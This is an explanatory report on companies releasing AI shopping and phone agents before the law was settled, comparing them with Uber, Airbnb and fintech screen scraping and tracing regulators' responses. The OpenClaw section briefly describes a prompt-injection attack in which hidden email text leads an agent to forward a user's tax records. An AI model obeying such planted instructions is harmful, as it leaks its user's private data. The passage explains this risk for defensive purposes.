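# Deploy-first strategies for AI agents and how regulators have responded

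## What AI agents do for users and what deploying first means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as browsing, buying or sending messages. An early consumer example was Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) distinguishes such "autopilots" from earlier "copilots" such as chatbots, which write an answer and leave the user to act on it.

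Several companies have released agents to the public before courts, legislators or regulators settled what the software may do on other companies' websites, or who is responsible for its mistakes. This is a deploy-first strategy, which means launching a product at scale before anyone has settled whether, or under which rules, it is legal. Ride-hailing, home-rental and financial technology firms used this strategy from the 2000s on, and governments responded with measures including court rulings, bans, new licences and supervised trials. The results of those measures are the main evidence on what might work for agents.

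### Buying a train ticket

Suppose a user types "get me to Lyon on Friday morning for under €80." The agent turns the sentence into a plan (find trains, compare them, log in, pay, save the ticket) and starts. But the user hasn't specified whether the ticket should be refundable, or whether a 5.40 departure counts as morning. Kolt raises the same problem with a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, asking what limits the order implies and when the agent must come back for consent.

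Lawyers treat this as a matter of authority. Under the common law of agency, a person is bound by a deal that someone else makes for them within the authority they gave. Software is not a person, so the doctrine applies to AI agents only by analogy. US statutes have recognized since about 2000 that a program can form a contract with no human watching. They help less when the program agrees to something its user never wanted, as agents sometimes do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices.

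Next the agent needs access to the rail company's pages. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a company that sells fraud prevention to online shops, describes two ways an agent can reach a shop. The shop can support a commerce protocol, a shared technical standard through which it gives the agent a checkout, or the agent can use the shop's ordinary pages as a shopper would, whether or not the shop has agreed. Walmart encourages agents to visit, while Amazon blocks Meta's agent, Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents break the conditions of use its customers accepted, as Mousicos reported in *Agentic AI* (2026). A site that objects can point to its terms of use and, in some countries, to laws against unauthorised access to computers.

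To buy something, the agent usually needs access to the user's account, either with the user's password or through a browser where the user is already logged in. The account may hold a home address, years of past journeys, a saved payment card and the names of people the user has travelled with. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that handles such data to have a legal basis, and the user's travelling companions never instructed the agent.

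Some users let an agent pay by giving it a card number. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Wallet, which the company unveiled in November 2026, connects agents to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets them pay within limits that the user sets. Payment law generally allocates a loss according to whether the customer authorised the payment. If an agent that the customer chose to use buys a ticket for the wrong Friday, the payment is hard to classify as either authorised or unauthorised.

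Finally, the agent reads the confirmation, saves the ticket and reports back. The user may discover only then that something went wrong, which is not rare. In autumn 2026, Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

### How many people let agents buy, and how many would

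The largest shopping agent is Muse, which Meta presented in September as a personal agent for everyone (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse now used it daily, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

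Agents still buy very little. Stripe, a payment processor whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts, recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is equal to roughly one dollar in 2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds it processed over the same shopping days in 2025 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Ndidi Oteh, who runs the marketing business Accenture Song, put agents at under 1% of US purchases that weekend and thought they could reach 10% a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Oteh's firm advises retailers on this technology.

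Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders on its network as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because the earlier figure was close to zero. The change in how agents placed orders is more informative. In the week of 7 September, when Meta launched Muse, 15% of agent orders went through shops' ordinary pages and the rest through a protocol. By the week of 23 November, 80% went through the ordinary pages. Shops had agreed to take orders through the protocol, but they may not have agreed to the agent orders on their ordinary pages, which became the majority in under three months.

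One survey figure looks far out of line with all this. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% of 2,026 US adults surveyed by SEON, another fraud-prevention company, said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. Many of them were probably counting chatbots as agents.

On attitudes the surveys agree better, though most of them come from companies with something to sell to shops or banks. Signicat, a Norwegian digital-identity firm, asked 4,050 adults in nine European countries, all of whom had applied for a financial product in the past year; the Taiwanese outlet behind 商傳媒's *歐洲最新調查：近七成消費者拒絕AI代客結帳* (2026) carried the results. Gartner (2026) asked 322 US consumers, a small sample. Chain Store Age published figures from an Accenture survey, and Visa (2026) has its own. Acceptance drops steeply as the shopper hands over more:

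| What the AI would do | Share who accept it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Look up products or fill in forms | 65% | 商傳媒 (Signicat) |
| Search for and compare products | 56% | Visa |
| Handle the shopper's payment details | under 40% | Visa |
| Choose the product within set limits, after which the shopper pays | 32% | Chain Store Age (Accenture) |
| Make a small purchase | 19% | 商傳媒 (Signicat) |
| Make the purchase decision, even for household supplies | 11% at most | Gartner |
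| Shop and pay on its own | 9% | Chain Store Age (Accenture) |
| Make a large purchase | 8% | 商傳媒 (Signicat) |

Older people are less comfortable letting agents pay for things. In the SEON survey, 65% of Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested, compared with 34% of Millennials. A right to return the item makes people more willing, though less than one might expect. According to Retail Dive, 42% of American Millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the item within seven days, and about a third would do so without that right. Who provides the safeguard seems to matter more. Visa found that 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI with payments and 61% did so if Visa secured the transaction, though Visa has a commercial interest in that result. Few respondents in these surveys have tried such an agent, so their answers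 are a weak guide to what people will do once a friend has used one without trouble.

### Deploying first into a legal grey zone

Muse closely fits the definition of a deploy-first product. Meta released it to millions of people while shops still disagreed over whether to allow it on their sites. Besides Amazon, Mousicos lists Delta, Yelp, eBay and Pizza Hut among the companies on whose sites Muse users ran into problems. The term "deploy-first" describes the timing and scale of a release, not whether it is legal. A company may have a respectable legal argument and deploy before a court rules on it. Some companies go further and adopt business plans that depend largely on changing the law, which the legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call regulatory entrepreneurship.

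Firms that deploy first usually work in a legal grey zone, where existing law neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids what they do, or forbids it but is not enforced.

Sometimes existing law does not cover a service. The European Union's first payment services directive, adopted in 2007, set rules for firms that move customers' money. It did not cover firms that only log in to read a customer's bank balance, so they needed no licence under it. A second directive has covered them since 2018.

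In other areas, a law exists but its reach is unclear. The text of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers, does not settle whether a customer's permission is enough for their software to enter a site when the site's owner objects. Amazon has taken this question to court in Amazon v. Perplexity.

Sometimes the law is clear but hardly anyone enforces it. From 2011, New York State banned rentals of entire apartments for under 30 days in most apartment buildings. Thousands of listings stayed up, and in 2014 the state's attorney general reported that 72% of the units that hosts rented out privately through Airbnb in New York City appeared to break the law.

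Gaps in the law, unclear laws and unenforced laws need different remedies. A legislature has to fill a gap, but a court ruling may be enough to settle what an unclear statute means, and enforcing a neglected one requires inspectors, data or larger fines. One statute can have more than one of these problems, as the EU's AI Act does. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before agents became widespread. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as "high-risk" systems, the category that carries most of its duties. For agents that are high-risk, those duties will not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

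### Two groups of earlier cases

Gig-economy platforms, chiefly ride-hailing and home-rental companies, use an app to match customers with people who drive their own cars or let their own homes. Airbnb started in 2008 and Uber opened in San Francisco in 2010. Taxi firms and hotels needed licences, inspections and insurance to sell much the same service. The platforms argued that they only ran software connecting two willing parties, and agent companies now make a similar argument when they describe the agent as the user's own tool. The platforms also grew so fast that regulators could stop them only by taking away a service that customers liked. Some of the harm fell on people outside the deal, such as the neighbours of a flat with new guests every weekend. The comparison is weakest on geography, because a city can stop a car at the kerb but has no such control over software that runs on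 a server in another country.

Financial technology firms are the closer match in how their products work. Budgeting apps such as Mint, which opened in 2007, asked customers for their online banking passwords and then logged in as them to collect balances and transactions. This is called screen scraping, in which software logs in with a customer's own credentials and reads or operates the pages meant for that customer. An agent that uses a shop's ordinary pages through a customer's account does the same thing, but ends with a purchase. In both cases, the customer has approved the software but the incumbent platform (the established site, app or bank whose service the newcomer's product accesses or competes with) has not. Plaid, which grew up in the 2010s by linking apps to bank accounts, also supplies the connector that Muse uses for agent purchases, according to Сизов. Unlike most shops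 and travel sites, however, banks already had supervisors with the power to set terms for everyone involved.

### Four tests of a response

To compare responses as different as a taxi ban and a banking rule, this report asks the same four questions of each. They are whether the response reduced the harm it targeted; whether firms complied in practice as well as on paper; whether it lasted, or a court, a legislature or a lobbying campaign undid it within a few years; and whether the useful service survived. The fourth question matters because removing a product would end almost any harm it causes, but would also end its benefits.

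The tests can conflict. A rule that passengers must approve every agent payment on their own phones would reduce wrong bookings. Firms would probably comply, since the change is cheap, and few people would campaign for repeal. But the agent would no longer be useful to someone who wanted it to buy a cheap fare released at two in the morning. A looser rule, with a spending cap and a button to stop the agent, would allow that purchase but also let more wrong bookings through. European consumers lean only slightly towards the strict version. In the Signicat survey that 商傳媒 reported, 39% wanted to keep final approval of payments, and another 32% wanted a way to interrupt or override the agent.

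## How companies gain by entering a market before the law is settled

When a company deploys a service without waiting for permission and it becomes popular, officials must decide whether to take it away rather than whether to approve something nobody has tried. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes how Uber, Airbnb and other companies used this strategy as a method for changing the law.

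### From grey zone to favourable law

A company using this strategy starts selling its service without asking regulators for permission. If an old rule seems to forbid the service, the company's lawyers argue that whoever wrote the rule could not have had such a service in mind. Barry and Pollman think a determined company can often create a legal grey area this way, and that at this stage the company cares little whether its reading of the law is correct. Uber reportedly ignored transport regulators' order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city. In Paris, it kept running its UberPop service after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines.

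Then the company tries to grow faster than officials can act. Uber cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and paid its drivers the difference. The cheaper rides brought in customers who were likely to complain if a politician tried to take the service away. Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, thought Airbnb would become a global business before hotels could react and governments could debate, pass and enforce new rules.

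When officials do act, the company calls on its users for support. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap that would have slowed Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed riders a 25-minute wait and then led them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

The company wants a law it can accept, or a reliable promise not to enforce the existing one, which is worth about as much to it. Uber achieved this in Virginia within weeks. When the motor-vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote in. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. The state later granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

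A law won in this way can be very narrow. Many US states require carmakers to sell through independent dealers, and Tesla wanted to sell directly. The law it obtained in New Jersey allowed it up to four dealerships and applied only to zero-emission carmakers the state had licensed before 2014, which in effect meant only Tesla.

### How it differs from lobbying and arbitrage

Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal and profitable. US carmakers have long fought fuel-efficiency rules, but they did not need the law to change before they could legally make cars. Lobbyists also tend to work out of sight, whereas Uber, which hired many lobbyists, wanted its fights to be as public as possible.

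Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form of a deal but not its substance so that a lighter rule applies, for example by writing up a loan as a sale with a promise to buy back. It works only while the gap in the rules stays open, so a company that relies on arbitrage wants the law left alone, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur wants it changed. The two can be hard to distinguish. Uber's claim to be a technology company rather than a taxi company looks a lot like arbitrage, since passengers got much the same ride as in a taxi, but Uber did not rely on that claim alone.

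Not every regulatory entrepreneur deploys first. Hyperloop Technologies, which planned to send passengers through vacuum tubes at over 700 miles an hour, could not run anything without rights of way, so early on it put a former White House deputy chief of staff on its board.

### When the strategy tends to work

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the published version of the same article, Pollman and Barry write that the companies most likely to succeed are well-funded startups that can add users quickly and cheaply, are in close contact with those users, and have a product with mass appeal.

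Contact with users matters because a company that knows where they live can direct each complaint to that user's own representative. Having both rich and poor users also helps, because US law changes most readily when high earners want it to, but people of modest means work better in advertisements. When San Francisco voted on tighter limits on short-term rentals in 2015, the campaign on Airbnb's side showed hosts who needed the income to pay for childcare or support elderly parents. Voters rejected the limits by ten percentage points.

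Which law a company risks breaking matters at least as much. Executives can treat a fine as a business cost, but not a prison sentence. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and Barry and Pollman report that mobile-payment companies have been more cautious as a result. State and city laws are easier to challenge than national ones because local campaigns are cheaper and a company can choose where to fight. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber launched in neighbouring towns, told Portlanders that it was just across the river, and later started in the city before officials had approved the service.

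The strategy is much less promising in court, because federal judges have life tenure and little reason to care how many people signed a petition. Napster, whose users shared music files, gained users from the publicity around the record industry's lawsuit but went bankrupt after losing it. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lobbied Congress and the communications regulator both before and after it lost at the Supreme Court in 2014, and it also went bankrupt. The law professor Michael Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that the strategy works against elected governments but offers little protection against a competitor with a right to sue, because a competitor does not need votes.

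### A worked example

A hypothetical company, with invented figures, expects a ruling on its product in three years. If it deploys now, it earns $40 million a year until the ruling, but faces a 50% chance of a $60 million fine at that point. Permission to operate after the ruling is worth $500 million. The company has a 60% chance of getting permission if it has built up a large customer base before the ruling, and a 30% chance if it has waited.

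| Expected value, $ million | Deploy first | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the ruling | 120 | 0 |
| Fine | −30 | 0 |
| Permission to continue | 300 | 150 |
| Total | 390 | 150 |

Without a fine, deploying would be worth $270 million more than waiting. The company expects to pay only half of any fine, so waiting becomes the better choice only if the fine exceeds $540 million. Real fines have sometimes been much smaller. Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million between them in Miami-Dade County, according to the business ethicist Robert Hughes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*.

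Now suppose the decision-maker ignores popularity, so the odds of permission are the same whether the company deploys early or waits. Deploying early then gains the company only its early profit of $120 million, and a fine above $240 million would make it wait. If the ruling also comes in half the time, the early profit falls to $60 million and the threshold to $120 million. A government can therefore deter the company with less than a quarter of the original fine if the decision is quick and made by someone who does not need votes.

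The example assumes that the company makes money from the start, but many startups lose money at first. Reports in 2015 put Uber's operating losses at $470 million on revenues of $410 million. If the company in the example lost $40 million a year instead of earning it, deploying would be worth $150 million, the same as waiting. The $120 million in losses and expected $30 million in fines would cancel out the gain from better odds of permission.

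In another respect, the example makes waiting look too attractive because it leaves out rivals. Uber began with licensed limousine drivers. Kang recounts that it lobbied local governments to prosecute Lyft and Sidecar for selling rides in private cars. Its chief executive called every Lyft trip a criminal misdemeanour. In 2012 Uber launched the same kind of service. A company that waits while its rivals deploy may find that they have taken the market by the time it gets permission.

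### Evidence from ride-hailing in US states

Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured how long US states took to legalise ride-hailing after its local launch, which was often illegal. They used survival analysis, a family of methods best known for studying how long patients live after a treatment. These methods can also use data from states that have not yet legalised ride-hailing, because the time since launch is the minimum each state will take.

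Deerfield and Elert drew their hypothesis from public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as other people do. They expected states that already regulated lightly to legalise ride-hailing sooner, and those states did. Light regulation may not be the whole cause, since such states could also have had weaker taxi lobbies. Whatever the cause, states with heavy rules left ride-hailing in the grey zone for longer, and in the invented example each extra year there is worth another $40 million to the company that deployed.

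Wen, Walker and Yue (2025), in *By the People and for the People*, examined whether rallying users improved a company's odds in US states from 2012 to 2019. Resistance was strong, and they count 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. Companies mobilise users where they are already in trouble, so simply comparing states would be misleading. The researchers instead used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects how much a company mobilises but should not affect the law in any other way.

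States where Uber and Lyft mobilised their users were more likely to legalise ride-hailing. They also tended to adopt stricter rules to protect those users, which the companies had not sought. Some users seem to have asked for things the companies did not want, as the link with stricter rules appeared only where users could edit the message they sent to lawmakers. A simple bargain, in which lawmakers traded legal status for tougher rules, seems less likely because stricter rules also came in after legalisation.

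### Most of the famous cases are survivors

Both studies cover ride-hailing, an industry that later gained legal status across most of the United States. They can help explain why some states moved sooner or regulated more strictly, but they do not show how likely a new deploy-first company in another industry is to succeed.

Uber and Airbnb are famous because they survived, and a company that copies them sees few of the others that tried the same strategy. One that failed was Cherry, a startup that washed customers' cars wherever they had parked. It would probably have needed zoning changes in many cities to expand, but it closed first for lack of business. ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a ballot measure to legalise marijuana and give its backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, but voters rejected it. No full list of such attempts exists, so nobody knows what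 share succeed.

Suppose the hypothetical company in the calculation above based its 60% estimate on well-known successes, and the true chance is 30%. If it earns money from the start, deploying is still the better choice, worth $240 million compared with $150 million for waiting. If it loses $40 million a year, deploying is worth nothing and the company should have waited.

### Is deploying first wrong in a democracy?

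Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship, by which he means openly breaking rules so that they stop being enforced, is presumptively unethical in a democracy. Any sizeable business relies on the law to protect its premises, bank accounts and contracts. On this view, business regulations belong to the same body of law, because they set the terms on which competitors may use their own property. A hotel owner, for example, is entitled to face competition only from lodgings that follow the rules. A company that breaks those rules but expects the police to deal with burglars at its office wants its own legal rights respected without respecting those of others.

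There are exceptions, such as laws requiring racial segregation, which nobody could reasonably defend. But Hughes holds that a company must obey if it relies on substantial property rights, if informed people can defend the regulation in good faith, and if the company can argue for change through a political process, even a flawed one. Otherwise a small group can overrule the majority without having to persuade it. If nine in ten residents support a limit on short lets and the rest ignore it, the limit stops working, because a city cannot check every flat without intrusive surveillance.

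Kang argues that deploying first can instead let the majority decide. If Uber had obeyed the order in San Francisco, officials would have settled the matter before most residents had ever ordered a car by phone. Deploying gives people some experience to judge by and forces officials to reconsider old rules that may mainly protect incumbents. Miami-Dade County, for example, required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead, and set minimum fares for those cars at more than three times the taxi rate. Uber launched anyway and later rallied its customers. In 2016 the county legalised ride-hailing and scrapped many of its rules for taxis as well.

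The public can also reject this strategy. In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft lost a public vote on their regulation by 56% to 44% and left the city, although they later got the rules they wanted from the state. Electric-scooter companies tried the same tactics in Santa Monica and failed, partly because people were tired of stepping around scooters. In New York, public opinion turned against Airbnb as residents blamed it for rising rents, and the city moved to strict enforcement.

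Political access is a weak point in the case against the strategy. Uber ran its UberX service illegally in Philadelphia until Pennsylvania changed the law in 2016. Hughes takes that change as evidence that legislators would have listened earlier. But Uber had spent two years building a following in the city by then, so the new law fits Kang's account equally well. Better evidence that Uber already had access to politicians is that it hired David Plouffe, a former adviser to Barack Obama, in 2014. Breaking the law can even reduce access. Dutch officials refused to work with Uber on new taxi rules while UberPop was still running, and Uber eventually shut the service down.

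A bigger problem with the feedback argument is that the public was trying a subsidised product. Riders who liked a fare below cost had not yet shown that they would like the full price. The feedback also came mostly from customers, because they were the people the app could reach. Other road users could not respond through the app, though one study that Hughes cites found that ride-hailing contributed more than anything else to the growth of congestion in San Francisco between 2010 and 2016. The stricter passenger rules that Wen and colleagues found suggest that lawmakers considered more than the company's own message, but those rules protected users rather than people who didn't use the service. Some effects are also hard to undo if voters change their minds. For example, the price of a New York taxi medallion, the permit to run a cab, fell from over $1 million in 2013 to under $200,000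 by 2016.

Hughes allows that Uber may have been justified in starting in Philadelphia, when it could argue in good faith that the taxi rules did not cover it. The dispute is over Uber's decision to keep operating after a court ruled in 2015 that the rules applied. Hughes has the stronger case on this point. Philadelphians had already had months to try the service, so continuing taught them little more and mainly preserved Uber's bargaining power.

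### Do the conditions hold for AI agents?

The conditions concerning money, growth and appeal largely hold. Barry and Pollman expected established companies to be more cautious than startups because they have a profitable business to lose. Meta is an established company, but it can afford a long fight, and Muse signed up millions of people within weeks. An agent company can add customers without recruiting drivers or hosts. It also has closer contact with its users than Uber had, because its agent works inside their accounts. The appeal is shallower than the sign-ups suggest, since many people want help comparing products but few would let AI shop and pay on its own.

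The legal conditions look much worse. In Amazon v. Perplexity, a private company is suing under a federal law, the CFAA. Napster and Aereo also faced private suits under federal law. In the invented example, popularity does not improve the odds in such a case, and a $240 million penalty is enough to make the company wait. Defeat is not certain, however. The makers of video recorders faced a similar threat from film studios and won at the Supreme Court in 1984, even though most of the justices had at first leaned towards the studios.

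Incumbents can also block agents from their sites, as Amazon does with Muse. Taxi firms had no similar way to stop passengers from booking an Uber. An agent company could therefore stop growing even if regulators do nothing.

These companies may already be deploying first where the likely penalty is mild. They have sent agents into shops that object, but they have been more careful with payments, where the law can be harsher. OpenAI's Wallet works through the card networks, and Muse uses a connector from Plaid. Using an existing payment system is also easier, which could also explain these choices.

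Agent companies would also struggle to find people like Uber's drivers and Airbnb's hosts, who could tell a city council that they would lose their income. Kang thinks the lack of such a group was one reason the scooter companies did badly. Most users of a shopping agent would lose only some convenience. Their agents could write a different letter to legislators for each user, but legislators would probably learn to discount these letters, because a letter that takes no effort to send is little evidence of how much the sender cares.

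## How AI agents reached the market ahead of the rules

Companies and programmers have released agents to the public mainly as web browser agents, chatbots with a built-in checkout, free software that people run on their own computers, and parts of phone operating systems. The legal question depends largely on who agreed to the agent in advance. A shop has to sign up before a chatbot can offer its checkout, but a browser agent can visit the same shop with only the user's permission.

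### Agents in web browsers

A browser agent uses a site's ordinary pages, so its maker needs no contract with the site and can launch on thousands of sites at once. The security firm HUMAN, cited by Mousicos, attributes an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests to Muse. Of these requests, 84% go to product and search pages, which is consistent with agents buying little.

It is unclear whether a site can keep out an AI agent that its own customer sent. Amazon's conditions of use bind the customer, who may be breaking a contract by using an agent, but that does not make the agent's developer a trespasser. A US appeals court has lifted an order that kept Perplexity's Comet browser off Amazon, but EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* notes that courts have yet to settle whether platforms can use their terms of service to block agents.

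### Checkout inside a chatbot

OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, at first for US sellers on Etsy. The shopper confirmed the order in the chat, but the seller still took the payment, shipped the goods and handled returns.

In June 2026, Tencent's messaging and payments app in China, WeChat, began letting developers of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, open their services to AI. The first testers included JD.com, KFC and the ride-hailing company Didi, according to *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026).

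The seller has agreed to the agent's access, so nobody disputes it. The law does not yet settle who pays if the chatbot describes a product wrongly, or what a chatbot that earns a fee on each sale must tell shoppers about how it chose the product. Signing up sellers also takes time, and by late November 2026 most of the agent orders Forter counted came through shops' ordinary pages instead.

### OpenClaw, an agent without an operator

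OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that users install on their own computer or a rented server. They connect it to an AI model they choose, give it access to their files, email and calendar, and send it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under another name. It took off in late January 2026, by which point more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network where agents post messages to each other. China Economic Review's *Agents of the future* (2026) describes an OpenClaw craze in China, where the authorities soon told state bodies to limit their use of the agent.

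Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that security specialists worried about the "lethal trifecta", their term for an agent that can see private data, read material written by strangers and send messages to the outside world. Suppose OpenClaw opens an email with hidden text telling it to forward the user's tax records. The model may mistake that text for an instruction from its owner, and it can both access the records and send them. Removing any one of the three abilities would stop this attack, but an assistant that cannot read incoming email or send replies is much less useful. Researchers also found control panels that users had left open to the internet and malicious add-ons that other people had written.

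Responsibility is harder to assign than it is for Muse. One person wrote the code and gave it away, a company supplied the model, and the user decided what the agent could reach. A regulator has no central service to shut down. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The user is therefore often the easiest person to hold responsible, although few users can judge the risk.

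### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone running a preview of an AI agent called Doubao Phone Assistant. Caixin's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025) reports that the phone was an engineering sample, sold in small quantities for 3,499 yuan, or about $493. All 30,000 units sold out that day, and one reseller asked for 36,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026).

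A user could ask for the lowest price on a pair of shoes. The assistant would open the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo in turn, compare prices, collect coupons and put the cheapest pair in the basket. The user only had to confirm the payment.

ByteDance's assistant read the screen and sent taps and swipes to whichever app was open. It relied on INJECT_EVENTS, an Android permission normally reserved for software signed by the phone's manufacturer. ByteDance therefore needed agreement from ZTE, but not from any app's developer. The method resembles the screen scraping of bank websites, except that one permission gave access to every app on the phone.

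The next day, WeChat started logging out some people who had used the assistant in the app, citing an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to turn the assistant off before continuing, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Taobao and the payment app Alipay also restricted the phone. The banks could not tell the agent's taps from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect.

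Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the phone might have triggered existing security controls. In remarks to staff quoted by 虎嗅, chief executive Ma Huateng later said Tencent opposed using tools like those of black-market cheats to record people's screens and send the recordings to the cloud, and called the practice extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

ByteDance quickly scaled back what its assistant could do. On 3 December it removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that pay users for repeated activity.

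Users also complained. In a widely shared video, since removed, a phone owner found that their bank balance was visible on other devices logged into the same Doubao account. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that the phone sent screen images to the cloud at each step of a task, but that ByteDance neither stored them there nor trained its models on them. Even if that is right, the images could include messages from friends who had never agreed to have them uploaded.

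Other phones had similar problems on a smaller scale. Sacks describes a study of six phones by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The institute found that agents read everything on the screen, including bank passwords and chats, through accessibility services meant to help disabled people operate a phone. Some phones left the permission on after the agent had finished hailing a car.

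Regulators did not step in at once. Sacks visited Beijing shortly after the launch and heard from industry contacts that officials were observing the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. They may have wanted a test case. This evidence is second-hand, but later events fit it. China issued its first guidelines on agents five months after the launch and a notice on agent phones eleven months after the launch.

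ByteDance's phone never reached the scale that gives a deploy-first strategy its leverage. Uber could threaten politicians with angry customers, but ByteDance had only about 30,000 buyers. WeChat has more than a billion users, and the phone's buyers needed it far more than they needed the assistant.

### The second phone

In May 2026 China's cyberspace, planning and industry regulators jointly issued guidelines on agents, as reported in Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026). The guidelines distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those the user may delegate and those an agent may make alone, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

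ByteDance and ZTE prepared their next phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, differently. In late August it became the first agent phone to receive the government approval that telecoms equipment needs, and it went on sale on 16 September, starting at 5,999 yuan. Four more agent phones, three from Honor and one from STEPX, received approval a month after the NaviX Ultra did (Yicai, *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*).

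Two days earlier, ByteDance had also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that let app developers forbid the assistant from operating their whole app, certain pages or certain actions. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate only apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat silence as permission and gradually extend the assistant to the remaining apps according to risk, though developers could still refuse later.

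Before SAEP, the agent's maker alone decided which apps to operate, and app companies had no formal way to object, so most of them quietly blocked it. *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (GeekPark, 2026) calls this a grey area. *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (China Central Television, 2026), from the state broadcaster, compares SAEP to robots.txt, a file listing the pages on a website that search engines should not visit, which began as a proposal and became a standard. The comparison leaves out an important difference in incentives. Search engines usually sent visitors to the sites they read, whereas an agent can use a shop without a person seeing its advertisements.

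A reporter who tried the second-generation Doubao phone on its first day found that the assistant could not post, order food or shop inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, but did work in ByteDance's own apps, according to 每日经济新闻's *豆包手机二代”落地* (2026). A week later, Tencent's game Honor of Kings began logging out some owners of the phone. ByteDance said the assistant had not interacted with the game, and neither company has explained the logouts.

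By the end of the 30 days, 155 apps had refused the Doubao phone assistant, including 66 from Tencent's group and 23 from Alibaba's. The chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi refused too, as did China's three largest telecoms operators, according to Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. The list reached 166 on 22 October, with Didi and Air China among the additions. ByteDance also barred the assistant from all financial apps rather than wait for banks and payment companies to refuse (凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026)). The 166 apps are a tiny share of the millions available on a phone, but they include many of the apps people would most want an agent to use.

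Early in November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. 赵 (2026) reports in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* that the notice calls for risk assessments, better testing before a device joins the network, and expert review of major updates. It also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents. This adopts the central idea of ByteDance's protocol, but how much it helps ByteDance depends partly on whether developers who declare nothing will still be treated as allowing agents.

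### How incumbent platforms respond

The easiest way for platforms to respond to agents is to restrict them through terms of service. Like Amazon, Tencent does this, banning unauthorised third-party software from its games, according to 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*.

Platforms also use technical blocks, because an agent's maker may ignore their terms. An app can look for signs of automated control, demand proof that a human is present, or end the session. These blocks may also lock out the account's owner if the security system cannot tell an agent from a thief.

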